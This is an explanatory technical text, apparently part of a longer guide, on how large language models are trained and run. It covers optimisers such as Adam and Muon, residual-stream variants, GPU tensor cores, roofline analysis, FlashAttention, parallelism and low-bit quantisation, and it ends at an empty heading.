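Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size. This works badly in a transformer, where some parameters have gradients thousands of times larger than others. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and makes the change

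−step size × m / √v

A parameter whose gradient is always 100 then moves as far as one whose gradient is always 0.001. If a gradient keeps flipping between 1 and −1, m stays near zero while v stays near 1, so the parameter hardly moves. AdamW, which has long been the standard version, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Adam adjusts each number in a matrix separately, while Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of independent components, each with its own strength, and in a gradient matrix a few components usually dominate. Muon averages the gradients over time, as Adam does, and then sets the strength of every component of that average to 1.

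For example, suppose the averaged gradient of a 2 × 2 matrix has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It has a component of strength 10 that acts on the sum of the two inputs and one of strength 0.1 that acts on their difference. With steady gradients, Adam divides each entry by its own size, producing an update with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This loses the weak component and changes only the response to the sum. Muon produces an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes the responses to the sum and the difference equally.

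Finding the components exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with repeated matrix multiplications. In DeepSeek-V4's version, each of the last steps replaces every strength s with 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, so a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one step and 0.999 after two.

Muon is usually said to match AdamW with about half the training compute, a figure Yandex's report cites from earlier work. That comparison used models trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and the saving might differ for models trained on far more tokens. Counting training operations can also miss some of Muon's overhead, because Muon needs each matrix in one place, while large training runs spread a matrix over many chips. Yandex roughly halved the time of each optimiser step by moving some matrices while the chips were still working on others. DeepSeek also chose Muon for V4, citing faster convergence and better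 stability, though it kept AdamW for the lookup tables and a few other parts.

### Widening or replacing the residual stream

One weakness of the residual stream is that everything a network computes about a token has to fit into one list of numbers as it passes from layer to layer. Another is that the stream is a running sum of layer outputs, which grows with depth. A hundred outputs of length 1 add up to a length of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, and to 100 if they all point the same way, so a late layer has to produce a very large output to make a difference. Researchers can delete a sizeable share of the layers from some trained models with little harm, which suggests those layers were contributing little.

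Hyper-connections address the lack of room by giving each token several parallel streams, typically four:

new X = M X + b f(a X)

X holds the four streams as rows. The weights a combine them into one input for the layer, the weights b distribute the layer's output among them, and the 4 × 4 matrix M mixes the streams. The layer stays as narrow as before, so the extra arithmetic is small. But M brings back the problem that residual connections solved, because the signal now passes through a long product of matrices. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model's loss surged about 12,000 steps into training.

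Their remedy allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. A matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns the values 10 and 2 into 9.2 and 2.8, and the total stays at 12. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property. The program enforces the rule only approximately, and the largest amplification was 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections, and training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek has since built the method into V4. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model that uses it but changes the scale of the layers' outputs, because repeated amplification could still produce extreme values in a very deep network.

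Moonshot's alternative, described in *Attention Residuals* (2026), applies attention to depth. Each layer scores the normalised outputs of all earlier layers against its own learned query, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer's input is the weighted average of those outputs instead of their plain sum. An early layer's output can therefore reach a late layer undiluted, and the average doesn't grow with depth. To save memory, the practical version groups the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and applies attention to the totals.

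This version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times the compute. It performed about as well as constrained hyper-connections, with roughly a sixth of their memory traffic. In a 48-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4, but the MMLU-Pro score stayed at 52.2. Moonshot ran these tests on its own method. Yandex later found a similar benefit, with a loss about 0.017 lower in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 uses the method at full scale.

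### Lower loss, or fewer obstacles?

In August 2026 Beren Millidge argued that the main purpose of such research is to remove obstacles to further scaling. Millidge thinks people mistake it for a search for adjustments that lower the loss at a fixed model size and computing budget. The smooth curves of the scaling laws appear only when no bottleneck limits the network, and each large increase in size exposes a new one. Residual connections made deep networks possible, mixture of experts let models store more without a matching increase in the computation needed to run them, and hyper-connections widen the residual stream, which is becoming too narrow.

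If this is right, many parts should do little in small models but be indispensable in large ones. According to Millidge, query-key normalisation barely affects a small model's loss, but large models become unstable without it. Yandex saw an even clearer case in a trial run of its 80-billion-parameter design, when the experts' outputs grew rapidly and the loss spiked, which had not happened in smaller models. A version with fewer layers but the full width failed in the same way, so depth was not the cause. A penalty on large expert outputs, which the smaller models had not needed, stopped the spikes without harming benchmark scores.

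Other parts help at every size. Microsoft AI kept 8 experts active and raised the total from 256 to 512, which gave a gain equivalent to using about 1.19 times the compute. With 1,024 experts, the gain was equivalent to about 1.35 times. The gains appeared across its series of test models, including small ones. Attention over earlier layers is harder to fit into Millidge's account. Moonshot tested it at five sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters, and it lowered the loss by 0.020 to 0.026 at each size. On Moonshot's fitted curve for ordinary models, those reductions are equivalent to using about 1.2 to 1.3 times the compute, with no clear trend across sizes. The advantage of constrained hyper-connections even shrank slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

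Millidge partly answers this by arguing that an obstacle is an inefficiency that starts small and compounds, rather than a hard limit, so removing it should help small models a little too. That is reasonable, but it implies that the benefit should grow with model size, and the published results for these two methods don't show that. The models tested may have been too shallow. Moonshot's five models had 12 to 17 transformer blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward network, and the problem the method addresses gets worse with depth.

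The account therefore holds up best for the parts that keep training stable, and it overstates the case for the rest. Microsoft's team also warns that the apparent benefit of a new component often shrinks as compute grows, so it tests each change at several sizes before adopting it. Both observations count against the strongest claim about scale, that today's designs only need to be larger. Anyone who had built Yandex's model by only enlarging a smaller one would have run into the loss spike, and the next tenfold increase may well expose a fault that no present model is large enough to show.

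## Tensor cores and the memory that feeds them

Many of the designs described so far trade one of a chip's resources for another, so whether they help depends on the hardware. Grouped-query attention saves memory traffic but hardly any arithmetic, while a mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not storage.

A graphics chip, or GPU, computes the colours of millions of pixels, using nearly the same calculation for each one. Its designers therefore gave it thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data. An ordinary processor uses much of its area to run a few varied sequences of instructions quickly. Neural networks suit the graphics chip because they rely on matrix multiplication, which is also repetitive. The product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices consists of 67 million dot products, which the chip can compute in any order.

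### What a tensor core does

Every instruction costs energy and time beyond the arithmetic itself, since the chip has to fetch it, decode it and move its inputs. For a single multiplication and addition, this overhead is far larger than the useful work. A tensor core reduces the overhead by doing a whole block of arithmetic per instruction. The original version, in Nvidia's V100 of 2017, computes

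D = A × B + C

where all four are 4 × 4 matrices. OLCF (2018), the American supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, shows the layout in its training slides: A and B hold 16-bit numbers, and C and D can hold 32-bit ones. Each of the 16 results needs four multiplications and four additions, so a core performs 128 operations per clock tick. With 640 cores and 1.53 billion ticks a second, that makes 125 trillion operations a second (125 TFLOPS). The V100's ordinary units reach 15.7 TFLOPS on 32-bit numbers.

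To multiply large matrices, the program cuts them into tiles. For each tile of the result, it multiplies the tiles along a row of one matrix by those down a column of the other, adding each product to a running total. The total needs the higher precision because 16-bit floating-point numbers above 2,048 are at least two apart. A program that added up 10,000 ones in that format would get stuck at 2,048, while a 32-bit total would reach 10,000.

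Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), in use since 2015, takes the same idea further. The original had a single grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, known as a systolic array. Each multiplier holds one weight. Inputs move across the grid one step per clock cycle while partial sums move down it, so the chip fetches each input once and uses it 256 times. But the grid's size is fixed, so a matrix only 64 wide leaves three quarters of it idle. Tensor cores are smaller, so they waste less capacity on matrices that don't fit, but they need more instructions and data movement.

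The two designs have since converged. A pair of processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips can work on a 256 × 256 tile with one instruction. Google's 2025 Ironwood TPU has about the same 8-bit speed as a Blackwell B200.

### Six generations of chips

The table below uses Nvidia's V100 datasheet (2018), its datasheets for the A100 and H100, and its specifications for eight-chip B200 servers, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. The B200's power figure comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. Speeds are in TFLOPS, except the A100's 8-bit speed, which is in trillions of integer operations per second.

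| Chip | 16-bit speed | Speed at lowest precision listed | Memory | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 300 W |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 624 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2,500 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
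| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | not listed |

Nvidia often advertises higher speeds than those in the table because it counts sparsity, a feature that skips zeros when the weights contain enough of them in a fixed pattern. Few language models have such weights, so the table excludes sparsity. The Blackwell Ultra row is for the version in large racks, which is somewhat faster than the version in eight-chip servers.

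Rubin is the newest chip on sale, and it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Its memory is a little slower than the "up to 22 TB/s" Nvidia had earlier given, a figure cited in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026). Nvidia doesn't list the power of the chip alone, but it fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2,500 W per chip, including other equipment.

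From the V100 to Rubin, computing speed rose 280-fold at each chip's lowest precision and 32-fold at 16 bits. Memory bandwidth rose 21-fold and memory size only ninefold. A program that could keep a V100 busy may therefore leave a newer chip idle while data arrives from memory.

### The roofline model

The number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory is its arithmetic intensity. The roofline model uses it to put an upper limit on speed:

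speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The limit on a program's speed rises in a straight line as intensity increases, then goes flat. On a B200 it flattens at about 280 operations per byte, which is 2,250 trillion operations per second divided by 8 trillion bytes per second. Programs are memory-bound below that intensity and compute-bound above it.

Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every 6 bytes moved, 4 read and 2 written. The B200 can do this at no more than 1.3 TFLOPS, less than a thousandth of its peak. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations and moves at best 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. For n = 8,192 the intensity is about 2,700, far to the right of the corner. For n = 300 it is 100, and the chip can reach at most 36% of its peak.

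Normalisation, softmax and the addition in a residual connection resemble the list example. They account for very little of a transformer's arithmetic but can take up a good deal of its running time. The usual remedy is fusion, in which the program loads the numbers once and performs several steps on them before writing the result back.

### Why one user is expensive

Generating text for a single user is extremely memory-bound. A dense model (one without experts) with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A B200 has to read all of it for each new token, which takes at least 140/8,000 of a second, or 17.5 ms. The arithmetic, 140 billion operations, takes 0.06 ms. The tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time, so making them faster would not help this user.

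Serving several users together helps a great deal, because they share each reading of the parameters. With B users, the model performs 140 billion × B operations for the same 140 GB, so the intensity is simply B operations per byte. Leaving the users' caches aside for the moment, the roofline gives:

| Users served together | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak speed |
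|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 57 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 1,800 | 11% |
| 281 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 16,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 62 ms | 16 | 16,000 | 100% |

Up to 281 users, each additional one is almost free. Beyond that, everyone waits longer and the total stays the same.

In practice, the caches limit how many users a chip can serve at once. With eight key-value heads, the 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of attention stores 328 KB per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. A B200 has 40 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for 15 such users. Reading their caches raises the time per token to 22 ms, and the chip runs at about 4% of its peak. Two B200s that divide the parameters between them have 220 GB left, enough for 83 users. Two chips can therefore serve more than five times as many users as one, provided they can exchange data quickly.

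A mixture of experts needs even larger batches. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so at 16 bits a server would have to process nearly 16,000 tokens together for each expert to receive an average of 281.

Reading a prompt is different because the model processes all the tokens in one pass, using each weight thousands of times. Training reuses weights in the same way. Both are mostly compute-bound, apart from some memory-bound steps, the worst of which used to be inside attention.

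### FlashAttention

The obvious way to compute attention is to write the table of scores QKᵀ to memory, read it back for softmax, write the weights, and read those again to mix the values. With 131,072 tokens and 16 bits per score, the table takes up 34 GB for a single head. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes the same output without storing the table.

The method uses a small, fast memory on the chip. In an A100, this memory holds about 20 MB in total and transfers data at roughly 19 TB/s, about ten times as fast as the main memory. The method has three parts.

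With tiling, the program loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values into fast memory, computes their scores there, and uses the scores immediately before moving on to another block. Only the inputs, the outputs and a few running totals move to and from main memory.

**Running softmax.** Softmax divides by the sum over a whole row, which isn't complete until the program has processed every block. So the program keeps three things for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials of the scores minus m, and the weighted sum of the values. When it finds a larger score, it rescales both sums.

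Suppose the first block has scores 2 and 1 with values 10 and 20. The maximum m is 2, the exponentials are e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, their sum is 1.37 and the weighted sum of the values is 17.4. The next block has one score, 4, with value 30. The new maximum is 4, so the program multiplies both old sums by e^(2−4) = 0.135 and adds the new terms. The sum becomes 1.19 and the weighted sum 32.3, and dividing the weighted sum by the sum gives 27.3. Ordinary softmax over all three scores gives exactly the same result.

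**Recomputation.** The backward pass needs the attention weights again. The program hasn't saved them, so it recalculates each tile from the queries, the keys and the stored totals.

Recomputation adds arithmetic but saves far more time by reducing memory traffic. For the attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100, the number of operations rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 ms to 7.3 ms. Dao's team measured speed-ups of up to 7.6 times on GPT-2's attention, and training the whole model was up to three times as fast as with a popular implementation. Earlier attempts to speed up attention mostly approximated it to reduce arithmetic, but many of those approximations saved little time because arithmetic wasn't the bottleneck.

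Later versions adapted the method to newer chips. The latest, *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, is designed for chips such as the B200, where the bottleneck has moved again. A B200's tensor cores are about twice as fast as an H100's, but the unit that computes exponentials is no faster. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head size of 128, the matrix multiplications in one processing block take 4 × 128³/8,192 = 1,024 clock ticks. The 128² exponentials, at 16 per tick, also take 1,024. On an H100 the multiplications would take 2,048 ticks, leaving plenty of time for the exponentials.

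The program therefore computes some of the exponentials on the chip's general-purpose units. It splits 2^x into a whole power of two, which is trivial in binary, and a fractional part, for which it uses a polynomial:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, and the true value is 1.4142. The program also rescales the running softmax only when the maximum has jumped by a lot, and corrects for the skipped rescaling at the end.

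FlashAttention-4 reaches 1,613 TFLOPS, or 71% of the B200's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, and up to 2.7 times as fast as an implementation in the programming language Triton. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and perform about as well, according to the team's *FlashAttention-4* blog post. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) has since added another 7.3% on average. These gains are much smaller than the original one, as expected when a program already runs at 71% of peak.

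Nvidia has meanwhile made its hardware faster at computing exponentials. Blackwell Ultra computes them about twice as fast as Blackwell. Rubin speeds them up by two to four times, depending on the number format, according to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*.

### Splitting a model over many chips

Training a model needs far more memory than running it. In the usual recipe, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: a 16-bit weight and gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and Adam's two running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.12 TB for these alone, which takes seven B200s to hold.

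The links between chips are much slower than the memory. A Rubin chip moves 19.2 TB/s to and from its own memory, 3 TB/s to and from the other 71 chips in its rack over Nvidia's NVLink, and 0.45 TB/s to and from the rest of the building. Each step outwards cuts the rate by a factor of six or seven. Engineers have several ways of dividing a calculation among chips, and they try to keep the parts that exchange the most data close together.

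- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients once per step, so this works even over slow links. A common variant saves memory by spreading the parameters and Adam's averages over the groups, which fetch them when needed.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts the matrices themselves. Eight chips can each hold an eighth of a layer's weights and then add up their partial results. In a model with 80 layers, this usually means 160 exchanges in every forward pass, so it needs the fastest links.
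- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips, which pass the tokens' lists along. Little data moves, but the later chips wait at the start and the earlier ones at the end. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). Eight stages and eight pieces waste 47% of the time, while 64 pieces waste 10%.
- **Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture on different chips and sends each token to the ones it needs and back again.
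- **Context parallelism** divides a long text. Each chip computes attention over its own stretch of keys, and the chips combine their partial results by the same rescaling that FlashAttention applies to tiles.

Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s, using tensor parallelism across the eight chips in a server, 16 pipeline stages, and data parallelism.

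### How much of the peak speed training reaches

Engineers measure the efficiency of a run by its model FLOP utilisation, the useful arithmetic divided by what the chips could have done at full speed:

utilisation = 6 × N × D / (chips × seconds × peak speed)

For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters. Google estimated in 2022 that GPT-3 had reached 21%, and reported 46% for its own PaLM model, trained on TPUs. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts.

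DeepSeek-V3's figure follows from the published size of the run, in which a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million chip-hours. That comes to about 340 TFLOPS per chip, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, and utilisation was only 17% of that peak. Meta got about 400 TFLOPS out of each chip in 16 bits. DeepSeek's throughput was probably lower because of the traffic between experts and the slower links of the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

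These numbers suggest that a well-run training job loses more than half of the advertised speed to communication, memory-bound steps and waiting, though they are two or more years old and the laboratories with the strongest models rarely publish theirs. Breakdowns also slow training. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1, about one every three hours, most of them due to hardware. The chip in the cost example at the start, which sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, would be a B200 running at 44% of its 16-bit peak.

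### Where the speed came from

In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a thousandfold rise in the speed of a single Nvidia chip over the previous ten years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 |
| Complex instructions, such as the tensor core's | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Manufacturing, which people usually associate with Moore's law, contributed surprisingly little. The total also somewhat overstates the improvement, because it compares 32-bit peak speed at the beginning with 8-bit peak speed at the end and assumes that the weights contain enough zeros to benefit from sparsity. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, the speedup is a factor of 31, or about 41% a year.

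That breakdown ended with the H100. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed has risen fourfold in four years, again about 41% a year, but for different reasons. Complex instructions can add little more speed, because by Dally's figures the overhead in a tensor-core instruction was already only about a fifth of the energy spent on arithmetic. Nvidia has instead built larger chips. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon and has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100. It is 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so speed per transistor fell slightly, and it uses 1.4 times the power.

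Smaller number formats still add a lot of speed. Rubin's 4-bit speed is almost 18 times the H100's 8-bit speed. Sparsity adds less than it used to, since Rubin's advertised 50,000 TFLOPS is only 1.4 times its speed without sparsity.

Peak figures can mislead buyers. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's analysis published before the chip went on sale, repeats Nvidia's claim that a Rubin rack can train 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor and run models five times as fast in a suitable 4-bit format, but predicts a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for most existing programs.

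Dally's breakdown covers a single chip, so it also leaves out the links between chips. A V100 exchanged 300 GB/s with up to seven others. Rubin raises this tenfold, to 3 TB/s, across 72 chips. Without that bandwidth, chips running a model the size of Kimi K3, which is far too big for one chip, would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

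## Quantisation: storing and computing with fewer bits

Smaller number formats were the largest factor in Dally's breakdown of how chips became faster. They also reduce how much memory a model takes up and how much data moves to and from memory, so they help even when the tensor cores are idle. However, quantisation introduces rounding error.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits pick a power of two, and the mantissa bits say how far the number lies between that power and the next:

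value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

The number 5, for example, is 2² × 1.25. A format with three mantissa bits has eight steps between 4 and 8 and can store 5 exactly. With one mantissa bit there are only two steps, so 5 must be rounded to 4 or 6. Zero and the smallest numbers follow a slightly different rule.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
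| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP8, version E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 has largely displaced FP16 in training because it has the range of FP32. Some gradients are smaller than FP16's smallest positive number, about 6 × 10^−8, and become zero in that format.

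### A scale for every block

FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each with a plus or minus sign. To store a group of numbers in FP4, the program divides them by a shared scale, rounds each result to the nearest FP4 value, and stores the scale as well. For example, dividing 0.11, −0.42, 0.07 and 1.20 by a scale of 0.2 gives 0.55, −2.1, 0.35 and 6. These round to 0.5, −2, 0.5 and 6, and multiplying by the scale again gives 0.1, −0.4, 0.1 and 1.2. The results are fairly close to the originals, but 0.11 and 0.07 have both become 0.1.

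If the last number is 12.0 instead of 1.20, the scale has to be 2. The other three become 0.055, −0.21 and 0.035, which all round to zero, and the block comes back as 0, 0, 0 and 12.

Numbers like that 12.0 are called outliers. Trained networks regularly produce them, particularly among the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. With one scale for a whole matrix, a single outlier could cause thousands of other values to be rounded to zero. Current 4-bit formats therefore give each small block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the values in its block. MXFP4, an open standard, has an 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, or 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per number. Nvidia's NVFP4 has an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, or 4.5 bits per number, plus a single 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

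The scales also differ in precision. MXFP4 allows only powers of two, so a scale of 0.2 would become 0.25, and the 1.20 in the example would come back as 1.0. NVFP4 stores the scale in FP8, where the nearest value is about 0.203, so 1.20 comes back as 1.22. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia study, describes 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens in each format. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, and the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model.

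### What fewer bits save

The table below shows the savings for the 70-billion-parameter model on a B200. The last column again assumes 8,000-token conversations with 16-bit caches.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the parameters | Minimum time per token | Users one chip can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 17.5 ms | 15 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 8.8 ms | 41 |
| 4.5 | 39 GB | 4.9 ms | 53 |

This requires storing only the weights in fewer bits, because the chip can expand each one to 16 bits after loading it. Faster arithmetic also requires representing the activations in fewer bits, because a tensor core generally takes both inputs in the same precision.

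### Rounding a finished model

The approach that needs the least computation is to train in 16 bits and round the weights afterwards. Rounding each weight to the nearest value works well at 8 bits but less well at 4. Two methods that need only a small sample of text do better than rounding to the nearest value.

GPTQ (2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Suppose two inputs are usually equal, both of their weights are 1.4, and the format holds only whole numbers. Rounding each weight separately gives 1 and 1, a total of 2 instead of 2.8. GPTQ rounds one weight to 1, adds the missing 0.4 to the other, and rounds the resulting 1.8 to 2, for a total of 3.

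AWQ, from 2023, identifies inputs that tend to be large, because errors in the weights they multiply do the most harm. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. With an input of 10 and a weight of 1.4, plain rounding gives 10 × 1 = 10 instead of 14. Doubling the weight to 2.8, which rounds to 3, and halving the input to 5 gives 5 × 3 = 15. The factor can't be too large, or it would raise the scale for the other weights in the block.

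Researchers often use quantised versions to fit a huge model into the memory they have. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used DeepSeek-V3 in 4-bit AWQ and a version of Kimi K2 with 4-bit experts. The Kimi version keeps attention, the shared experts and the output layer in 16 bits.

Rounding afterwards has an awkward property, which Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found by training 465 small models and quantising them with GPTQ. The damage grows as the number of bits falls, which is no surprise, but it also grows with the amount of training data:

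added loss = c × (D^u / N^v) × e^(−P/g)

P is the number of bits after rounding, N and D are again parameters and tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since u and v are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. This may be because longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding it does more damage. Past some point, extra training data makes the quantised model worse. This is a problem for companies that train small models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, since those are the models they most want to quantise.

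### Training with quantisation in view

A developer can avoid much of this damage by letting the model adapt to rounding during training. In quantisation-aware training, the optimiser keeps a precise copy of every weight, but the forward pass uses the rounded version, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would be useless. The backward pass therefore treats the slope as 1.

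OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in this form in 2025, having trained the experts' weights in MXFP4 after pretraining. These weights make up more than 90% of the parameters. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and takes up 65 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB chip. At 16 bits it would need 234 GB.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar method. The program rounds each high-precision weight to 4 bits, then converts it to FP8 for the calculation. The conversion loses no information, because FP8's two extra exponent bits can cover the differences between the blocks' scales. DeepSeek could also reuse its 8-bit training software unchanged. When the model generates text for reinforcement learning, it runs on the 4-bit weights themselves, so it behaves as it will for users.

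Finished models seem to lose little performance at 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit version of Nvidia's Super model with the version Nvidia released in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The NVFP4 version scored 0.1 points lower on average over ten benchmarks. The differences ranged from 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, to 1.9 points higher on GDPval, which tests professional tasks. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

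### Training in 8 bits

Neither approach makes pretraining cheaper. That requires the chip to do the matrix multiplications of training in the smaller format. Each layer has three: one in the forward pass, one to compute the gradient for the layer's inputs and one to compute the gradient for its weights.

DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open-weight model trained this way in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the program gives each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. Earlier schemes had needed the wider range of E5M2 for gradients, but this fine scaling let DeepSeek use the more precise E4M3 throughout. The tensor cores on that generation of chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total, so DeepSeek's program moves the total into an ordinary 32-bit register after every four instructions.

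*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that in trial runs with models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of BF16's. *To FP8 and Back Again*, a sceptical study first posted in 2024, later argued from the same design that DeepSeek would not have had to write its own software if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. That was a reasonable criticism of those methods, but by 2025 Nvidia was describing 8-bit training as widely adopted.

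### Training in 4 bits

Training in four bits is much harder. In a 2025 study, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62 for the FP8 model. It was further behind on code, at 56.7 against 59.5, though Nvidia suspects noise in one of the tests. The training recipe has four parts, and removing any of them made the loss worse.

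One technique is **stochastic rounding** of gradients. Suppose a thousand gradients each equal 0.1 after scaling, and the nearest values the format can represent are 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding turns every gradient into 0, so they add up to 0 instead of 100. Stochastic rounding turns each into 0.5 with a probability of one fifth and into 0 otherwise, so they add up to about 100. Individual values become less accurate, but the errors cancel out over time. Ordinary rounding is still used for weights and activations, because in the forward pass the extra noise does more harm than the bias it removes.

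Another part, the **Hadamard transform**, spreads outliers over their block by replacing the numbers with scaled sums and differences. In a block of 16, an outlier of 12 contributes only 12/√16 = 3 to each mixed value, so the block can use a much smaller scale. Mixing both inputs of a dot product in the same way doesn't change the result. For example, (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 11. The sums and differences are (3, −1) and (7, −1), and half their dot product of 22 is also 11. Nvidia uses the transform only for the weights' gradients.

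Each 16 × 16 block of weights shares one scale, so the forward and backward passes round the weights identically. If each scale covered only a row of 16 weights, the backward pass, which uses the transposed matrix, would group the weights differently and round them differently. The gradient would then be computed for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

Finally, about 15% of the layers, most of them at the end of the network, stay in BF16, because training diverged when Nvidia quantised every layer. The lookup tables, the output layer, normalisation, softmax and the attention scores also stay in 16 or 32 bits, as do the optimiser's averages and its master copy of the weights. The master copy needs more precision than BF16 because updates are tiny. Repeated updates of 0.001 would never change a BF16 weight of 1, for the same reason that a 16-bit running total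 stops growing.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the largest test so far, in which Nvidia used this recipe to train a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Training a second model in 16 bits for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took saved copies from three points in the run and continued each for 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than theirs. That may understate how much 4-bit training raises the loss, since each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

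The run broke down twice. After about 8 trillion tokens the loss shot up. Nvidia traced this to the output layer, where it had begun adding up gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to reduce communication, and the smaller contributions disappeared. Going back to FP32 solved the problem. The second breakdown, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 did not prevent it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause. Nvidia avoided it by starting to lower the step size earlier, and also shortened the planned run.

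### Improving the 4-bit recipe

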